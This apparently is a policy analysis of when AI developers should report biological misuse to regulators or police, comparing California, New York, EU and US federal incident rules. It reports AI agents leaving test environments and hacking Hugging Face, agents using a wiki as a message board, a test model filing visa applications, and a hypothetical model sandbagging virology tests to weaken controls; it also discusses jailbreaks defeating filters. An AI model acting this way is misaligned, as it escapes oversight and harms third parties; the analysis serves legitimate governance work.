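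A conversation can mislead a reviewer about the user's intent. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer, tests chatbots for dangerous advice. He sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, and often plays a version of himself, according to a New York Times article excerpted by the MIT Media Lab. A reviewer could read his conversations accurately and still mistake him for an attacker.

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist, a scientist studying pathogens for safety reasons and someone planning a crime. He thinks only behaviour across several sessions can reveal a credible threat (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). Patterns are better evidence than single messages, but they mainly show persistence, and researchers such as Esvelt are also persistent.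 A stated wish to hurt someone is more informative because research seldom calls for one. Its absence is much less informative, since a careful attacker would leave it out.

Vetted access gives the reviewer more information for judging a request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all check users before granting them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. If the developer knows a user's identity, employer and project, the reviewer can ask whether a request fits the project. Detailed questions from a virologist about the virus she studies are unremarkable. If she suddenly asks about an unrelated toxin, the developer can ask her institution for an explanation before it considers calling the police. Dario Amodei wants vetted-access schemes to build on the protocols that drug companies already use for dangerous material.

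These schemes also make an expert-level question on the public product somewhat more suspicious once most professional virologists use the vetted version. Reviewers should not read too much into such a question, because students, independent scientists and people whose applications failed will still use the public product. Vetting does not prove good intentions either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can use stolen identities, and a genuine scientist can have bad motives.

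### How OpenAI handled two sets of warnings

The best-documented decision about whether to refer a user to the police concerns a shooting. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible or imminent planning". In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI later discovered she had evaded the ban with a second account.

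OpenAI then told Canadian ministers that it had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago" and would refer the June account if it were discovered today. The new criteria allow for users who never mention a target, means and time. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, reviewing recent bans might have turned up the account. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from the Canadian AI minister's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

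It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A referral might still have given them information they lacked. The province sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026, but the courts have not yet ruled on whether the company was responsible.

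*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes another Wall Street Journal investigation, published in July 2026, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Most of the requests were about poisons, according to OpenAI. Experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

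Mediafax's *WSJ* reports that one user received detailed instructions for making the toxin ricin and then said something about killing their parents. It adds that people familiar with such requests, which other companies' chatbots also received, could not tell whether they were real attempts or tests. That uncertainty could justify not acting on an isolated question about a pathogen, but it is a weaker excuse in the ricin case, where the user had instructions for making a poison and mentioned possible victims. The full conversation might make the remark look less serious, but on the reported facts the case deserved at least an urgent investigation.

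OpenAI's emphasis on imminent harm suits shootings better than biology. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and still struggled for eight weeks with harmless tasks. Someone building a biological weapon might work for months before the risk became imminent, and the police might then have only days to act. In its biology post, OpenAI says instead that it may notify police "in egregious cases", but it does not define them. A better test for biology would be whether the person credibly intends harm and is making progress towards it.

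### A scale of events

The cases above differ in seriousness and in what an outside body could do about them. The scale below has five levels for user behavior and also includes two developer-side events.

| Event | Case for a duty to report | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the model refuses a dangerous request | Totals show whether attempts are rising | The safeguard worked, and most of these users are harmless |
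| Level 2: a user gets past the safeguards without any sign of harmful intent | Someone with worse aims could use the same gap | The user has probably done nothing wrong |
| Level 3: a user tries repeatedly and shows signs of harmful intent | The developer may be the only one who knows, and a banned user can go elsewhere | Testers and novelists can look much the same |
| Level 4: there is also evidence of physical steps, such as obtaining materials | Others can still intervene | Legitimate laboratories take similar steps, and the developer rarely has good evidence of them |
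| Level 5: someone comes to harm | Investigators need the records to find the cause and prevent another attack | The model's contribution may be unclear, and the report comes too late for the victims |
| Widespread safeguard failure | One fault can help many users at once | Every safeguard has gaps, and a description of one could help attackers |
| Theft of the model | The thief can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor use | Early evidence may be uncertain, and publicity could hamper the investigation |

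Individual reports at level 1 would give a regulator more paperwork than it could handle, so a periodic count is enough. The count should include how many users kept trying after being blocked, because the total alone would rise whenever the developer made its filter stricter.

Level 2 covers conversations like the one in which a chatbot gave David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, dangerous steps he had not requested. The regulator needs to know about the gap in the safeguards but has no reason to know who found it. If many users get through the same gap, the developer should treat it as a widespread failure.

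The hardest judgements are at level 3. The reported ricin conversation appears to belong here, and so might some of the biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, although a hidden location alone would not qualify a case. A duty to report at this level makes sense only after an investigation, because otherwise the regulator would receive unexamined suspicions. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the case for reporting is strong, since a ban alone didn't stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT.

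At level 4, physical steps count only alongside signs of intent, because buying laboratory equipment is not evidence of misuse by itself. For example, a doctor in Gujarat, India, allegedly planned an attack for the Islamic State and had begun trying to obtain ricin from castor beans when police intervened, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. A developer would seldom learn of such an attempt unless the user described it or uploaded a photograph. When it does learn of one, it has little reason to withhold the information.

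The main dispute at level 5 is over causation. A developer might argue that its model added nothing the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. That argument matters for liability but is a poor reason not to report, because the developer would be judging its own responsibility. The attacker's use of the model while preparing should be enough to require a report.

Developers often fix safeguard failures quickly. NTI notes that OpenAI monitors social media and runs special programmes to find security holes so that it can patch them fast. But a patch does not undo the answers users have already received, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. The reporting duty should cover universal jailbreaks and faults that leave many users without a working filter. Developers can log minor bypasses that reach only harmless material without reporting them.

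Model theft is rare enough that a duty to report it would add little work, and the developer can't undo a theft. To prevent it, OpenAI restricts and monitors access to its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and runs a programme against insider threats. Developers should have to report a theft once they strongly suspect it, since proof may take weeks. It is less clear whether the duty should cover secret distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the original's answers. The copy may lack some of the original's abilities, but its owner can release it without safeguards.

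### How many flags are false

A worked example shows why the early stages of detection are a poor place for a reporting trigger. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer handles 10 million biology conversations a week, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

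The filter rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. As a result, fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations is malicious.

Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. This leaves 8.55 true cases and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of the remaining cases are true. Suppose a deeper investigation then keeps 90% of these true cases and 5% of the false ones.

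| If the developer reports after... | Reports a week | Reports a year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| the automatic flag | about 10,000 | about 520,000 | 0.1% |
| human review | about 109 | about 5,600 | 8% |
| investigation | about 13 | about 660 | 61% |

If every automatic flag had to be reported, the authorities would receive half a million reports a year, too many to read properly. Reporting only after human review would make the number manageable, but eleven of every twelve reports would still concern an innocent person. Individual reports should therefore be required only once an investigation has confirmed a case at level 3 or above. The regulator should receive only totals for cases below that level, and reports on gaps in the safeguards should leave out the user's identity.

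If the developer has to report only after an investigation, 2.3 of the 10 malicious conversations will go unreported. Only 0.5 of these slip past the filter, and the other 1.8 are lost between the filter and the end of the investigation. The developer could also avoid reporting by never finishing an investigation, so investigations need a time limit. At any stage, the developer should report an explicit and credible threat to someone's life straight to the police.

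The result depends heavily on the number of malicious conversations, which nobody knows. If there were one a week instead of ten, under 1% of the cases left after human review would be real misuse, and if there were a hundred, 46% would be. Developers should therefore record how many of their cases investigation confirms and adjust the trigger accordingly.

In this example, reducing false flags helps much more than catching more malicious conversations. If the filter caught 99% of malicious conversations instead of 95%, the share of true cases after review would rise only from 7.9% to 8.2%. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the share would rise to 46%. Vetted access could have much the same effect if nine in ten false flags came from scientists who then moved to a separate service.

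However, developers have good reason to try to miss fewer cases, because a single missed case could be catastrophic. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems called for near perfection in a 2025 interview with Axios, saying that neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient. A filter that misses fewer cases will usually flag more harmless conversations. It can still be the right choice for blocking answers, where a false alarm deprives the user of one answer. A false report to the police does far more harm, so the threshold for reporting should be much higher than the threshold for blocking.

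The example also treats each conversation separately and assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every flag. Real attackers probably have several conversations, and reviewing them together would make intent easier to see. But the harmless conversations that the filter wrongly flags may also be the ones reviewers are most likely to misjudge.

### A report to a regulator and a referral to the police

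A report to a safety regulator is mainly about the AI system and rarely needs to include the user's name. The regulator needs to know what the safeguards missed, how often, and whether other developers could have the same problem. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane argues that the UK government should learn of novel harms through an incident reporting system rather than from the news. His examples include detected misuse of AI in developing biological weapons, which may call for an urgent response.

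To act on a referral, the police need the user's identity and the evidence of intent, and they may search a home or make an arrest. Cases at levels 1 and 2 do not justify a police referral. The developer should report a confirmed level 3 case to the regulator, and also to the police if the intent is credible. It should report a level 4 case to both. The developer should not wait to complete the regulator's form before calling the police.

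US federal law leaves referral largely to the companies, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Therapists often have a legal duty to warn potential victims. But TechCentral.ie reports that, according to Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient under current law.

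Companies already report child sexual abuse material at scale. Anthropic reported 613 items to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. Its software compares uploaded files with a list of known images, so staff don't have to guess what the user intended. No such list would work for biology, because the same question about a virus can come from an attacker or a vaccine researcher.

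### Privacy and freedom of research

Jenin Younes, a civil rights attorney, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could infringe constitutional rights. Developers already scan conversations, so a duty to report only what they find would require no new monitoring, but a company could then avoid reports by looking less carefully. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring, and Younes's objection would still apply to that minimum. Limiting the standard to a short list of the most dangerous biological subjects would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

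Referrals also bypass a protection that users have when police request their data. OpenAI (2026) discloses user data at a government's request only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for the content of conversations and other files, and one of 10 emergency requests. When a company volunteers a conversation, no judge has reviewed the case. Anthropic's updated privacy policy lets the company volunteer data from consumer accounts on a "good faith belief", according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The best available response is to keep referrals few, disclose only the relevant conversations and have someone outside the company check a sample afterwards.

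People may also avoid discussing their mental health or private thoughts with a chatbot if they fear being reported. Developers can reduce that fear by telling users plainly what they monitor and when they share it. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed in the middle of a long blog post that it might refer threats to the police, and Al-Sibai of the website Futurism reported an angry reaction.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that monitoring tools may flag minority groups more often because of biases in their training data. She also points out that AI companies lack therapists' training in assessing threats and their professional accountability. OpenAI partly addresses this by consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Some people propose an independent body that would set reporting protocols and assess threats without revealing users' identities.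 It could also check for bias by comparing how often flags prove false for different groups. A single company has little incentive to publish that comparison.

Scientists have their own reason to worry about being reported, because their work resembles misuse more closely than most people's does. A researcher who expects a police visit may avoid useful questions about a pathogen or move to a model without monitoring. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Esvelt would restrict more biological information and share it only with approved users. This would protect approved scientists from suspicion but disadvantage everyone else, so its fairness depends on the approval process. For a scientist with a plausible project, a call to the institution's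 biosafety officer will usually settle the matter with far less harm than a police visit.

These objections are strongest against broad reporting duties and automatic referral. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026), an opinion article on the Canadian case, argues that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. It also objects to thresholds that nobody outside the company can examine. Publishing the threshold would help, but the published version should describe the kind of evidence required without listing the words or behaviour that trigger the filter.

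## What the law requires in late 2026

A developer that bans a suspected attacker, or finds that a jailbreak has defeated its biology filters, usually has no legal duty to tell a government. The incident-reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union mostly apply once someone has been harmed. In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, but it named no penalty for companies that don't.

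### The duties side by side

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. In the EU, the reporting duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models sets out how signatories can meet that duty.

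| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined almost identically | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
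| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
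| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Its definitions and deadlines may differ from California's, so developers should work from its final text.

SB 53 requires more companies to report incidents than it exposes to fines, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, must report. But the attorney general can seek a penalty only from large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

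New York's final law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. The original bill's limits were ten times higher, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. For a big company, the EU's maximum is far higher than New York's, at 3% of annual turnover, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

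When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than its length. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats this as a marked difference between the laws. But *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the final amendment, describes the 72 hours as starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a company could spend three weeks working out whether its model had contributed to a poisoning and still report on time.

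An earlier version of the New York bill left less room for delay. Its 72-hour period could also start once the developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An online encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, says New York also has a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Developers should check this deadline in the statute before building a procedure around it.

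Article 55 itself has no fixed number of days. Providers must report relevant information on serious incidents "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The Code fills the gap with deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
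- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations

A company then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for these reports, based on the information listed in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This should make companies less reluctant to report an incident before they know who was at fault.

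California requires much less. A report there must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify individual companies. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive. A company filing in New York should confirm beforehand how the new office will treat its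 report, because the office can still make its own rules.

### What the definitions say

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury
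- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

To be reportable, biological misuse by a user will nearly always have to qualify as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In a biological case, the model must have given "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The parts of New York's incident definition that IRMI reproduces also match California's.

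The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization" is ambiguous. Suppose an attacker uses a model's advice to try to infect thousands of people but kills three. On a narrow reading, nobody has to report it, because the risk was the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and that did not happen. On a broad reading, the developer must report it, because the attack made a foreseeable and material risk real and the three deaths resulted from it. The narrow reading is slightly closer to the ordinary meaning of a risk materialising. A cautious developer should still report, since the report stays out of public records and failing to file a required one could cost it $1 million.

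The definition also has exceptions, including one for risks from information that people could already find "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same argument, that the information was already available, in the April 2026 dispute over chatbots' advice. If a developer made that argument successfully after a real attack, it might have had no duty to report, however many people had died.

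The scope of the exception would depend largely on the word "form". A plan that puts the right facts in order and leaves out the wrong ones is arguably different in form from the same facts scattered across dozens of papers. If that reading is correct, the exception covers a model that repeats a textbook but not one that selects facts as a specialist would. The internet-only comparison that could settle the April dispute would also be useful evidence on this question.

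Another exception covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This will become more important as AI agents become able to run biological design tools for their users. A developer could argue that the design tool made the dangerous prediction and that its own model only operated the tool. The counterargument is that the user could not have operated the tool without the model, which may well be true for a novice.

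The EU's definition is broader about harm and vaguer about what caused it. Article 3(49), as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
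- serious harm to property or the environment

One seriously ill person is enough to require a report, even if the model gave only public information or its help was below an expert's level. The word "indirectly" also makes it harder for a developer to argue that the attacker, rather than the model, caused the harm.

Companies have little official guidance on how the serious-incident rules apply to chatbots and similar products. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems under Article 73, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system, whereas Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of the underlying model. When another company has built a product on the model, the provider may learn of an injury late or never.

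### Biological cases under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the scale of events used to judge misuse. It leaves out duties created by anything else about the case, such as a promise in the company's own safety framework.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the model refuses a dangerous request | No duty | No duty |
| Level 2: a user gets past the safeguards without harmful intent | No duty | No duty |
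| Level 3: a user tries repeatedly and shows signs of harmful intent | No duty | No duty |
| Level 4: there is also evidence of physical steps, but nobody is hurt | No duty | No duty |
| Level 5: an attack kills or seriously injures a few people | Probably no duty | Report, if the model contributed |
| Level 5: an attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Report, if the model gave expert-level help and no exception applies | Report, if the model contributed |
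| Widespread safeguard failure, no injury | No duty | No duty |
| Theft of the model, no injury | No duty | Report, under the Code |

A foiled attempt therefore falls outside all three laws. For example, the Gujarat doctor allegedly tried to obtain ricin for an attack, but police stopped the plot before anyone was poisoned. Even a developer with complete evidence of the plot in its logs would have had no harm to report. The same applies to the ChatGPT user who reportedly received instructions for making ricin and then mentioned killing their parents, as long as nobody was hurt. Anthropic's five biological cases from 2026 involved no known injury, so Anthropic appears to have had no duty under these definitions to report them as incidents.

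California's 24-hour rule probably doesn't cover a biological attack that is still being planned. The rule applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a biological attack counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused harm. The rule would apply if an attacker had released an agent, many people were ill and more were likely to become infected, but not the day before the release, when a call to the police could do the most good. The developer can and should still make that call, but SB 53 does not require it.

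The definitions also exclude even serious safeguard failures if they cause no injury. If a developer found that a universal jailbreak had been letting hundreds of users past its biology filters for a month, none of the definitions would cover it until someone used the answers to cause harm. The weakness that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra falls even more clearly outside them, because OpenAI corrected it before release.

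The laws differ most over small attacks. If someone used a model's advice to make a toxin and poisoned one relative, an EU provider would have to report a death or serious illness to which its model had contributed. The case would fall far short of California's threshold of 50 victims. Several small poisonings by different users would not be combined to reach it, because SB 53 counts the victims of a single incident. Toxins suit small attacks better than contagious agents, and most of the requests in the July 2026 investigation of ChatGPT concerned poisons. California's definition therefore does not cover the form of biological misuse that users seem to ask about most.

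An attack can count even if it injures no one. In California, a livestock or crop disease that destroyed more than $1 billion of property could qualify if a frontier model had given expert-level help with the attack. In the EU, serious harm to property or the environment is enough, with no minimum sum.

Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury, when it is too late for the state to warn anyone. The Code is the only one of these instruments that covers theft before someone is hurt, and it requires an initial report within five days. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

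California and New York require a report when a model deceives its developer, even if no one is injured. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on virology tests so that its developer will apply weaker controls. The developer would have to report this if it had not designed the test to provoke deception and the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak would not count as this kind of deception, because the user deceives the model.

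### How a case below the threshold can still come out

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also comply with the framework, and a breach carries the same fine of up to $1 million as a failure to report. A company that promised in its framework to tell the authorities about foiled biological attacks would have an enforceable duty to do so. But the statute doesn't require any company to make that promise, and the fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

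Large developers also have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could show that a helpful-only model used inside the company had become dangerous, but they would not cover customers' use of models.

SB 53 allows employees to report more than it requires the developer to report. It protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose information to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, but no one needs to have been hurt. If a developer chose not to disclose a widespread failure of its biology filters, the engineer who found it could lawfully go to the attorney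 general. The protection would be harder to claim for a report about a single suspicious user, since the danger has to come from the developer's activities.

New York nearly adopted a much broader reporting duty. The earlier wording, as reported by Mondaq, covered events that had caused critical harm and events suggesting that a model "could cause" it. The list of reportable incidents in National Law Review included critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a frontier model. Such wording would probably have required a developer to report a universal jailbreak in biology, and perhaps a foiled attack too. The final amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law closer to California's.

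A "could cause" standard might have covered every imperfect filter, and companies that feared a fine would have sent thousands of trivial reports. The narrower definition avoids this but goes too far, because it can leave out a confirmed level 4 case, which is neither trivial nor common. As a result, the two states now learn of biological misuse mainly when it is too late to prevent the attack.

### The first test of the EU duty

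The EU's duty has already led to an inquiry, though over hacking rather than biology. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had caused similar incidents, and both companies told the Commission before the news became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August, when its powers over general-purpose models began.

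The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, external evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. These requests come before any formal proceedings. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

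By 7 September OpenAI had filed an incident report on a separate case, in which thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. A Commission spokesman confirmed the report but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Without that date, or the date OpenAI discovered the activity, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met any deadline.

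In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* cites a Euronews report that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary information insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

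Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so some legal experts conclude that it does not cover an attack during an internal test. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (full statement in Punto Informatico). That reading is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by calling its riskiest activity a test. However, the exemption's wording does not clearly support it, and a company facing a fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

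It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. A break-in with no injuries falls under Article 3(49) only if it seriously damaged property or infrastructure, or breached fundamental rights obligations. The Code's reference to serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but the Code is voluntary and cannot expand the Act. If the Commission treats the attack as reportable under the Act itself, it will be interpreting "serious harm" broadly, and the same interpretation could cover some biological cases with few or no victims.

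Under the Commission's position on tests, it is fairly clear that a provider has nothing to report if a red-teamer gets dangerous biological answers from an unreleased model in a closed exercise, because the effects stay inside the test. The provider would have to report if someone then stole the model and used it to make people in Europe ill. Cases in between are uncertain, such as an agent that places a real order with a DNA supplier during a test. On the official's reading, the Act would apply because the order affects the market, but the order would count as a serious incident only if harm followed.

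By early November, the inquiry had produced no finding that either company broke the Act. Virkkunen said that requests for information are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow. According to cash.ch, she said that current risks mainly involve cybersecurity and that the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons is a more serious danger for the future.

### The federal position in the United States

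The US federal government has so far relied mainly on demands and voluntary guidance. President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is another of its leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

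The Force made its demand after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website. The Force said that companies had a mandatory national security duty to report incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that it would not tolerate late reports. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the statement specified no penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that no details were given on how compliance would be monitored.

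The demand does not have the force of a statute. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting and that a timely, comprehensive reporting process was one of its main priorities (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The Force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations to the president.

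Companies would still be unwise to ignore the demand. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models with almost no notice, so the government can punish a company without a reporting law. It is hard for a biosecurity team to know what the demand covers, because Clayton's examples concern AI agents that act on their own and compromise websites, and he did not mention a customer who asks for help with a pathogen. A developer with good evidence of a biological plot would do best to disclose it anyway, since the reasons for telling the police apply whatever the Force meant.

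The official guidance is more precise and leaves out most user misuse. On 16 October, the federal standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their central term is "control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's ability to oversee them or the limits it set on their task.

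The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get help with a biological weapon is an adversarial source, so the model's answer is not a control incident, even if the attack kills thousands. The agencies excluded such cases because their practices concern failures in which the AI system is itself the source of the danger. The remedies, such as shutting down agents and rebuilding their test environment, would do little about a malicious customer.

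Some biological events fit the definition. An agent that was supposed to analyse data but operated a laboratory robot without permission would qualify, since the agencies list the unauthorised manipulation of physical equipment as an example. An agent that contacted a DNA supplier on its own initiative would also qualify if this compromised the limits on its task. The chatbot that gave David Relman dangerous steps nobody had requested is harder to classify, because he had asked for help with the subject as part of a test, and the practices are mainly about agents that take actions rather than chatbots.

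The practices also cover near misses, which the agencies define as events that did not become control incidents but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under the practices, operators should first meet their legal reporting duties, then share information on incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Unlike the state laws, the federal guidance does not require that anyone be hurt, but it excludes cases involving an attacker's instructions, so neither covers a foiled attack by a user.

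NIST may later fill some of this gap. It plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That part would presumably be voluntary too.

Two proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a draft by Representative Moran, also deal with incident reporting, but neither binds developers unless it becomes law. A federal statute could displace the state duties, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order, which IAPP says relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

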